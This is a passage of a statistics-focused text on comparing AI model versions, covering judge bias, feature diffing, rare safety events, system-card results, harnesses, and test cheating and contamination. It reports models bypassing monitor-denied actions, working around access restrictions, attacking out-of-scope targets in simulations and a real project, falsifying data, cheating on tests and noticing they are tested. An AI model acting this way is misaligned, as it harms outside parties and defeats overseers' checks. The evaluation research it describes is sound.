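Judges may also favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose two versions are equally good, but on 20% of prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If the new version always comes first, it will win 60% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 prompts, position alone would put the result more than six standard errors from an even split.

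The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and count the two verdicts as one observation. When position decides the verdict, each version wins once, so the evaluator counts the prompt as a tie. The other 80% of prompts still split evenly. Randomizing the order also removes the bias on average and needs half as many judgments, but it leaves the position effects in the results as noise.

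Wins and losses behave like flips, so the sample-size formula from the section on statistics applies. If 60% of prompts produce a clear winner, the evaluator needs about 1,900 prompts to detect a 5-point gap between the shares of wins and losses. For the null comparison, the evaluator judges pairs of answers that both came from the old version.

Swapping the order of the answers can't cancel a judge's preference for something one version does more often. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A judge who liked tables could prefer the preview even if its content were no better.

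### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Kempf and colleagues looked for any differences between the two versions rather than testing for a particular behaviour. They collected both versions' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users, and a language model described the differences within each pair. Software then grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the preview uses more tables". An AI judge checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, deciding which version, if either, showed the behaviour more.

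They measured a hypothesis's frequency, the share of prompts on which the judge saw a difference, and its accuracy, the share of those differences that went in the predicted direction. These correspond to the flip rate and the share of flips in one direction. The net difference between the versions is therefore

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

They also tested the method on models with known alterations, including a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% but an accuracy of 100%. This means the responses differed in the predicted direction on all of about 17 prompts, which would happen by chance about once in 130,000 tries. The hypothesis that an altered Gemma model invented more facts had a frequency of 26.5% and an accuracy of 72%, a net difference of nearly 12 percentage points.

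But the method missed the main change to the Gemma model, which was trained to assume that the user was female. This assumption rarely showed in answers to these prompts, so no comparison of the answers was likely to find it. The method instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

A search like this generates many hypotheses, and some will pass a test by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. A language model compares pairs of answers, typically 20, and proposes a difference. A statistical test then checks that difference on held-out answers, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

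### Comparing the models' internal representations

Researchers with access to both models' files can also look for differences that haven't yet appeared in any answer. They call this model diffing, although Kempf and colleagues use the term for comparisons of answers too. For each token, a model calculates thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour, such as refusing a request.

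A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations, *x*_old and *x*_new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the standard calculation, in which each W is a table of numbers that the crosscoder learns:

1. It converts both sets of activations into feature strengths and averages them: *u* = ½(W_old *x*_old + W_new *x*_new).
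2. It keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. It uses the remaining features to reconstruct each model's activations, with a separate set of output vectors for each model.

Training adjusts the tables and vectors to make both reconstructions as accurate as possible. Each feature ends up with two output vectors, *d*_old and *d*_new, and their lengths indicate how much each model uses it:

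R = |*d*_old| / (|*d*_old| + |*d*_new|).

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature, a value near 1 that only the old model does, and a value near 0 that only the new model does.

These labels can be wrong. Some crosscoders are trained with a penalty that favours short vectors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that if a feature is weaker in the original model than in its chat version, this penalty can shrink the original's vector to zero, making a shared feature look new. Most of the supposedly chat-only features in that kind of crosscoder had this problem or a related one. The labels can also be unclear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two model designs. Its features did not separate clearly into shared and model-specific groups, and some apparently shared features pointed in opposite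 directions in the two models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, which is that ordinary crosscoders may overlook real differences. They tend to learn shared features, because these help to reconstruct both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation where they knew the correct answer, this method found more of the features unique to one model but usually produced more false positives.

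One study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a dictionary of 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A feature reserved for Llama was about American exceptionalism. A second comparison unexpectedly revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright.

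Steering means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature while the model is writing, to check what the feature does. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Across 30 prompts, steering each of the two main political features strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model.

These successes are a small selection, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features assigned to one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They reserved 5% of the dictionary, at least 6,500 features, for such features and describe five from the Llama–Qwen comparison as meaningful. They filtered for features that looked potentially concerning and then presented the clearest examples, so five in 6,500 is not a confirmation rate. They recommend the method as a first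 screening, with other tests to confirm what it finds.

Steering shows that a feature can change what a model writes, but not how often the two models behave differently without steering. To measure that, the evaluator still needs to compare their unsteered answers to the same prompts.

The results also varied with the random starting point and the size of the reserved section. Across five training runs, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower Chinese political features two or three times. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

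Jiralerspong and Bricken's method had trouble in preliminary comparisons between a model and its own fine-tuned copy. Such a pair is closer to successive versions separated by a routine update than Llama and Qwen are.

### Sensitivity and meaning

A more sensitive measurement is often less informative about quality. For example, Gao and colleagues' test compares the wording of answers. If an evaluator instead checks whether each answer is correct, the test detects only differences in accuracy. These are easier to interpret, but the test has less power to detect that a model has changed at all, because it misses every change that leaves the number of correct answers the same.

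Almost any change to a model's weights slightly shifts its token probabilities, so comparing them on 48 tokens can be enough to detect one step of fine-tuning. Most such shifts probably make no difference to users, and neither this measurement nor Sheng and Lu's warning signs can reliably identify the ones that do. A paired benchmark can show that accuracy fell by 1 point, but it needs about 7,800 questions to detect this reliably at a flip rate of 10%.

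The probability of the correct answer partly avoids this trade-off because it is both precise and tied to a task, but it works only when the model answers without reasoning. In other cases, an evaluator can use cheap monitoring to decide when to run a paired benchmark and a search for differences to decide what the benchmark should cover.

The table covers the three questions from the first section for each method. No measurement alone can show that the version caused a change, so the last column lists the main alternative explanation to rule out.

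| Method | Access needed | Has the model changed? | Is it worse? | Is the version the cause? Rule out: |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong scores | Answers | Yes, if flips exceed the null rate | Yes, on the tasks tested | A change in scoring or serving |
| Graded scores | Answers and a grader | Yes, if grades shift | Yes, if the grade reflects quality | A change in the grader |
| Probability of the correct answer | Next-token probabilities | Yes, even without flips | Yes, for answers without reasoning | Rounding errors from different hardware |
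| Divergence on fixed text | All next-token probabilities | Yes, even for very small shifts | No | Rounding errors from different hardware |
| Tests of output distributions | Several answers per prompt | Yes, for moderate changes | No | Different sampling settings or hidden instructions |
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities of the top few tokens | Yes, even for very small shifts | No | A change in hardware or software |
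| Side-by-side judgement | Answers and a judge | Yes, if one version wins more often | Yes, by the judge's standards | The order of the answers |
| Search for differences in answers | Answers and a language model | Yes, for behaviours confirmed on new prompts | Only if the behaviour is clearly harmful | Chance findings among many hypotheses |
| Comparison of internal features | Both models' activations | Suggests where to look | No, without a test of behaviour | Errors in how the crosscoder assigns features |

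## Safety-relevant behaviour and rare events

In the running example of a 1,000-question test, pairing cut the number of questions needed fivefold because both versions were mostly right on the same questions. Harmful behaviour is usually much rarer than a wrong answer, so neither version does anything harmful on nearly every prompt. Pairing then saves prompts only if the few that trigger harmful behaviour in one version also trigger it in the other.

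### What pairing saves when events are rare

For a harmful behaviour, a flip is a prompt that triggers it in one version but not the other. If *p*_old and *p*_new are the two versions' rates and *q* is the share of prompts that trigger both, the flip rate is

*f* = *p*_old + *p*_new − 2*q*.

Suppose the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the events are unrelated, *q* is 0.1% of 0.3%, which is close to zero, and *f* is about 0.4%. The sample-size formula from the section on statistics then gives about 7,800 prompts for each version, almost exactly as many as an unpaired comparison would need. If every prompt that triggers the old version also triggers the new one, *q* is 0.1%, *f* falls to 0.2%, and about 3,900 prompts are enough. This is the minimum, because the rate can't rise by 0.2 percentage points unless at least 0.2% of prompts flip.

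Both figures are approximations. A test of 3,900 prompts would produce only about eight flips, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. The error is small in this case, since an exact test would have about 79% power instead of 80%. With unrelated events and 7,800 prompts, the exact test's power is somewhat further below 80%.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed by much more when the change is small compared with the rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance by looking up answers online. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 8,100 runs of each model if the two models' cheating were unrelated, but only about 500 if Sol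 cheated only on tasks where GPT-5.4 did too. An evaluator who knows only the two rates can't tell which figure is closer to the number needed.

Overlap also depends on how consistently a prompt triggers the behaviour. If 1% of prompts are risky, and each risky prompt triggers the behaviour in the old version on 10% of attempts and in the new version on 30%, the overall rates are again 0.1% and 0.3%. But when each version answers a risky prompt once, both misbehave only 3% of the time, so pairing lowers the requirement from 7,800 prompts to just about 6,700. An evaluator who knew which prompts were risky could test those alone and would need about 60.

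### Small agent tests

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agent tests are slow and expensive, so many have only a few dozen tasks. In the two-sided exact test, the smallest significant result is six flips, all in the same direction. On a 60-task test, that is a difference of 10 percentage points, and no smaller observed difference can be significant.

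Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, calculated how often a 60-task test would detect a true difference:

| True difference | Chance of detection with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.1% | 400 |
| 5 points | 7.9% | 157 |
| 10 points | 56.3% | 78 |
| 15 points | 90.3% | 52 |

By these calculations, the minimum detectable difference with 60 tasks is about 13 points. The table's figures hold only if every flip goes the same way. A single flip in the opposite direction raises the number required in the main direction from six to eight.

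Sethi tested ways for a model to double-check its answers to 60 arithmetic problems. The model had made only four mistakes, so even a perfect method could correct only four answers, which gives a p-value of 12.5%. Similarly, if the old version of a model misbehaved in four of 60 safety scenarios, an update that eliminated the behaviour would still not show a significant improvement.

Two versions can also both reach the top of the scale. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that weren't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The pass rates clearly separate Sol from both Astra versions but don't show whether the Astra versions differ. A true success rate as low as 76% is still plausible after 11 successes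 in 11 runs, as is one as low as 78% after 12 in 12. A graded measurement, such as cost, may do better. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, but an evaluator would need to know how much the cost varied between runs before relying on that gap.

### When nothing happens

If a behaviour's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

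1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without an event, the limit is 0.3%. The new version in the worked example has this rate, which is three times its predecessor's, yet it would still complete a 1,000-prompt test without an event about one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an event, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

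Repeats of the same task don't count as separate trials if the claim is about tasks in general. In one of Sethi's experiments, two methods had the same outcome in all 90 pairs of runs. If those pairs had covered 90 independent tasks, the upper limit on the flip rate (how often the two methods' outcomes differ) would be 3.3%. They covered only 26 distinct tasks, so Sethi reports an upper limit of 10.9%.

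Automatic stopping rules need care when no events have occurred. AISI says its optstop software keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Ten runs without an event give a stable estimate of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Comparisons in a system card

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document OpenAI published to accompany the model, includes a paired comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on safety. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to its models. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each version write a new final turn, while another model simulated the responses of software tools. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to,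 such as deleting stored data without asking.

The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns at level 3 and 34 of Astra's, or 0.135% and 0.063%, which OpenAI describes as 53% fewer. The text gives no confidence interval and doesn't say how many tasks led to flags for both versions. The evidence is weakest if none did, which would leave 107 tasks where only one version was flagged, 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 4,000 tries. Any tasks flagged for both versions would lower the two counts equally and make the evidence stronger.

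The size of the improvement is less certain. With no overlap, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The interval would be wider if many of the tasks came from the same few projects. Each version also used its own standing instructions, so the comparison covers the model as OpenAI deploys it, not just the change in its weights.

The card compares the two versions on many other tests, including these:

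| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a monitor had denied | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in office work, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

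OpenAI ran the same evaluations on both versions but reports each version's rate separately, so readers can't count the cases whose outcome changed between versions. The text gives no uncertainty intervals or numbers of runs for these results. Most of the gaps are probably too large to be noise, but without the number of runs, readers can't calculate how high the true rate might be when the reported rate is zero. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of attacks on the planted target doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

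The office results show how much a difference between versions can depend on the set-up. The confirmation policy tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Astra's rate of harmful outcomes was 15.4 points lower than Sol's without the policy and 5 points lower with it. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is more relevant to them.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra on a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The different numbers of runs are reasonable, because 100 runs are enough to show that a rate is near one third, but if Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with a prompt explaining the harm inaccurate data would do, and saw no falsification in those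 runs.

The 10,000 runs put Astra's true rate on this task between about 0.10% and 0.27%. Because they all used the same task, they give almost no evidence about whether Astra would falsify data in a different kind of research. Apollo gives little weight to the low rates, partly because Astra often expressed awareness that it was being tested.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

AISI tested the same two versions and found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model difficult cybersecurity exercises with a list of permitted targets. A simulated internet appeared to be accessible, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The researchers counted how often each model instead attacked software belonging to people outside the exercise. All the attacks were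 simulated, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues report the same rates, rounded to whole numbers, and 0% for the older GPT-5.5. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so the apparent trend across all three models is less certain than the gap between Sol and Astra.

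The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. They set aside the ten that had most often provoked Astra in early testing and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. The text gives no confidence intervals. The most cautious treatment of the repeated runs assumes that all five runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, which leaves only 90 independent observations. Even then, the difference of 22.9 points would be about 4.2 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 34 points.

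What the gap measures is less clear. Some runs ran out of budget while the model was stuck on an early step, so the rates understate how often the models would have completed an attack with more time. If Sol got stuck more often, part of the gap reflects skill rather than willingness. Astra also reasoned more often about whether it was in a simulation, which the researchers think may explain part of the increase.

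The rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. OpenAI's system card gives results from an earlier version of this evaluation, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and reported 29%. The two reports may not have counted the same actions, but the change suggests that comparing a new model version's rate on a revised test with an old version's rate on the original could be misleading.

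On the ten most provoking scenarios, Astra carried out the most severe form of attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This drop of 44 percentage points is nearly twice the gap between the two versions, so an evaluator who tidied up the instructions between testing the old version and the new one could easily reverse the result.

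Astra did better than Sol on the comparisons in OpenAI's table and worse on AISI's. Both results can be correct, because each test covers a narrow set of situations. Combining them into a single figure for Astra's safety would require knowing how often each situation arises in use.

### Prompts chosen to provoke

The earlier example with 60 risky prompts shows why evaluators look for prompts that provoke the behaviour. Running each prompt repeatedly gives a good estimate of how often the behaviour occurs on those prompts. The comparison is fair only if the way the evaluator chose the prompts doesn't favour one version.

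Suppose two versions are equally safe, and every prompt in a large collection triggers harmful behaviour in each version on 10% of attempts. An evaluator runs the old version once, keeps the prompts that triggered harmful behaviour, and runs the new version on those. The old version's recorded rate on the selected prompts is 100%, while the new version's will be about 10%, so the update appears to have removed nine tenths of the harmful behaviour even though it had no effect on safety. Running the old version again on the selected prompts, as a null comparison, would reveal the error, because its rate would also be about 10%.

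A fresh run corrects only for luck. If the prompts exploit a weakness that only the old version has, the old version will do badly on them every time, and the new version will look safer even if it has acquired a different weakness. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, has this problem. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected. OpenAI reports 95% intervals for these results, but they don't correct for the choice of prompts.

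Half the jailbreaks came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, which helps show that Astra hadn't merely learned to refuse familiar attacks. The comparison is still uneven, because that attacker was also aiming at older models. A fairer test would give an attacker the same amount of time against each version, then run both versions on all the prompts it found.

Selecting scenarios can also bias a comparison against the new version. AISI's ten most provoking scenarios were those that worked best on Astra, so they would exaggerate its disadvantage against Sol. Souly and colleagues used them to study Astra's reasoning and the effect of clearer instructions, not for the main comparison between versions. They selected another set of scenarios for producing high rates in Sol, and they warn against comparing rates between the two sets.

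Evaluators can also start a run just before the point where a model might misbehave. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replaced the history of that run with a summary ending just before a key step in the attack, and restarted the model in a simulation. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

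Three in 25 is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. That range is narrow enough to show that the instruction was not reliable, but too wide to compare Mythos 5 with a slightly better successor. If a later version's true rate were 6%, detecting the improvement would take about 350 runs of each version.

Järviniemi and colleagues used the same method on several other models, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never attacked. Starting every model from the same summary makes the comparison more direct, but the summary describes work that Mythos 5 did, and another model might never have reached that point by itself.

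### From provoked rates to everyday rates

Users will encounter a behaviour at a different rate from the one measured on provoking prompts. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator can multiply the rate on each kind of prompt by that kind's share of use and add up the results. In the earlier example, risky prompts make up 1% of use, so rates of 10% and 30% on them contribute 0.1% and 0.3% overall. If their true share is 0.1%, both estimates are ten times too high, but the new version is still three times as risky as the old one.

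The calculation also assumes that neither version misbehaves on the other 99% of prompts, which a test limited to the risky prompts cannot check. If each version misbehaves on 0.1% of those other prompts, the overall rates are about 0.2% and 0.4%, and the risk has doubled instead of tripling.

Evaluators who restart a model from a critical point partway through a task need a similar multiplication to estimate the overall rate of harm. If 1% of ordinary runs reach that point and 12% of restarted runs cause harm, the estimated overall rate is 0.12%. This estimate is valid only if the restarted runs resemble those that reach the point naturally. Evaluators must also measure how often each version reaches the point, because an update could make a model less likely to get there but more likely to cause harm once it does.

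Another approach can estimate the probability of events too rare to observe directly. Evaluators estimate each prompt's probability of triggering the behaviour, fit a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extend the curve to the number of prompts the model will receive in use. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range and that future prompts come from the same mixture as the test prompts. A new kind of misuse would break both assumptions, and the two versions' curves may diverge beyond the tested range, where there are no data.

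Changes in mild misbehaviour, which is common and so simpler to count, may not be a reliable guide to changes in severe misbehaviour. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, a reduction of 30%, while severe flags fell by 53%. The severe count is small enough that the two reductions may not really differ. But one category, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more frequent even though the total fell, so an evaluator who used the total as a proxy for that risk would have predicted the wrong direction.

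### Claiming that risk has not increased

OpenAI reports that Astra generally handled harmful requests involving images better than Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. The lack of significance doesn't show that Astra is as safe as Sol in that category, and the statement doesn't indicate whether the test used 100 prompts or 100,000.

A developer who claims that a new version adds no risk therefore needs an equivalence margin. Because a fall in harmful behaviour is welcome, the test only has to rule out an increase as large as the margin. Suppose both versions misbehave on 0.1% of prompts, independently of each other, and the developer sets the margin at 0.1 percentage points. Showing with 80% power that the new rate has not doubled would take about 12,400 prompts. A margin of 0.01 points would take more than 1.2 million.

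The test needs far fewer prompts if they are chosen to provoke the behaviour. If the risky 1% of prompts trigger each version 10% of the time, a margin of 0.1 percentage points overall corresponds to 10 points on the risky prompts, and about 110 of them would be enough. But the claim about everyday use then depends on the 1% figure being right and on the other prompts not triggering the behaviour.

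The margin should reflect how serious the harm is and how many people use the model. At 10 million prompts a month, an increase of 0.1 percentage points means 10,000 more harmful responses each month. That may be tolerable for rudeness, but not for useful advice on making a weapon. For the most serious harms, any margin large enough to test directly may be too large to accept, so the developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

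Small increases can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the rate by 0.09 points, each could pass a 0.1-point margin against its predecessor, even though the total increase is 0.9 points. Also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would reveal the drift.

### Trials with people

Some risks depend on what people can do with a model's help. To find out whether a new version makes it easier for beginners to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, researchers have to observe beginners attempting it. The same person can't attempt it afresh with each version, because what they learn the first time will help them the second.

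The simplest solution is to randomly assign each person to one version, which makes the comparison unpaired. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% would then take about 350 people in each group. Researchers can recover some of the benefit of pairing by testing everyone's skill beforehand and adjusting for it. If the skill test correlates with success at 0.6, they would need about 230 people in each group.

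In a crossover trial, each person uses both versions, but on different tasks. Half the participants start with the old version and half with the new one, and the researchers also vary which task comes first. This balances the average effects of practice and task difficulty, but it still relies on people learning about as much from either version. If they learn more from the new version, those who start with it will do unusually well when they move to the old one, and the trial will underestimate the difference between the versions.

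## Errors that pairing does not remove

Pairing removes only what affects both versions equally. Suppose each version's average score is its true performance plus a bias, a lasting error that doesn't average out as the test gets longer. Then

measured difference = true difference + (*b*_new − *b*_old),

where each *b* is one version's bias. If the biases are equal, they cancel. If they aren't, the gap between them becomes part of the result, just as a drain between the two river stations would add to the factory's apparent pollution.

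A longer test doesn't remove bias caused by the test software, and it makes that bias more likely to be mistaken for a real difference. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the software lowers the new one's score by 1 point. At a flip rate of 10%, a 1,000-question test would show a significant difference about 17% of the time, and a 12,000-question test would show one about 93% of the time. Running the old version twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because any bias would affect both runs equally.

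Even when both versions are tested the same way, their scores can be biased by different amounts. A scoring program that rejects a fifth of all correct answers takes 16 points from a version that gets 80% right, but only 14 from one that gets 70% right. The measured gap is then 8 points instead of 10.

### The harness around the model

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. It passes the model each question or observation, stores the history and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover, shows how much a harness can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long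 conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The measured gain from low to maximum effort is 45.2 points with the Standard harness but 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for a difference.

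The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's score used the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's used the Standard one, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the gap is 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the published 92.1-point gap come from changing the harness, along with a small change in Astra's effort setting.

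OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's release. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 25 points, compared with about 37 for Astra on the hidden games. The two sets of games differ, so these figures don't show exactly how much the harness's effect differed between the models, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same.

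Running both versions in the same harness can still bias the comparison. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a version trained to rely on that reasoning will see its score drop more than the other's. Running both versions again in a second harness is a stronger check. If the difference between versions is similar in both harnesses, the harness probably didn't cause it. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both of its harnesses.

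*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares versions on matched combinations of task and harness. It keeps a combination only if both versions completed enough runs and were capable enough at the task. On 227 of 719 combinations, Opus 4.6 showed some harm and Opus 4.8 showed none in four runs. The reverse happened on seven. For two Qwen versions, the counts were 310 and five. Chance can't plausibly explain these splits, but *V³AST-Bench* warns that they don't isolate the effect of training.

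### When a model cheats on the test

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates for Sol, depending on how the analysis treats such attempts:

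| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval doesn't contain the other two estimates. It accounts for random variation but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate at least 24-fold. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

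Cheating biases a comparison between versions if one cheats more than the other. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with the same type of harness. In an invented example with 1,000 tasks, each version honestly completes 600, but the old version passes another 20 by cheating and the new one passes another 120. The new version leads by 10 percentage points if cheating counts as a pass, and the two versions tie if it counts as a failure.

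| Treatment of cheating | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 points |
| Discard the attempt | 61.2% | 68.2% | +7.0 points |
| Count as success | 62.0% | 72.0% | +10.0 points |

None of these is necessarily the difference in ability, because nobody knows how many of those tasks each version could have completed honestly. The new version's true rate is between 60% and 72%, and the old version's is between 60% and 62%, so the difference could be anywhere from −2 to +12 points.

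Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves each version with a different set of tasks, which breaks the pairing. Dropping a task for both versions whenever either one cheats would restore the pairs, but the remaining tasks might still be unrepresentative. METR found that discarding Sol's cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run both versions again on the repaired tasks. Until then, the evaluator can report the difference under each rule and check whether the conclusion changes. The same reviewers should look for cheating in both versions' transcripts without knowing which version produced which, because a version that hides its cheating better would otherwise gain points. Both versions also need identical instructions, since METR believes that the exact wording can affect how often a model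 cheats. An evaluator also cannot use a correction from another test. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4.

### Questions from the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. Newer versions are usually trained on more recent data, which is more likely to contain a public test. The score difference between two versions then includes any advantage the newer one gained from that exposure.

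OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The company gave GPT-5 the details of each software problem and up to 15 turns to get task-specific information from the other models. A second AI model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to them. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number.

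Even if every model has seen some of the test, they may not all have benefited equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the problem statement. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement didn't, along with the software release that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-question test, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure could therefore explain a gain of that size, although OpenAI gives direct evidence of recall only for individual examples, not for all 31.

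OpenAI recommends privately written tests. When comparing versions, it helps to run a newly written test alongside a public one. Suppose the new version leads by 6 points on 1,000 public questions and by 2 points on 1,000 new ones, with a flip rate of 10% on each. The 4-point discrepancy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Contamination is a likely explanation, but the new questions could also test different skills. Writing them to the same specification as the public ones makes that less likely. The evaluator also has to keep the new questions off any service whose provider might train on them, because that would contaminate the new test too.

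### Faulty questions

In the same audit, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, demanded a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full test. If no version could pass them, they would lower every score and shrink every difference by about a sixth. But a version trained on the original fix may produce the missing name, so that training can help more on a faulty problem than on a sound one.

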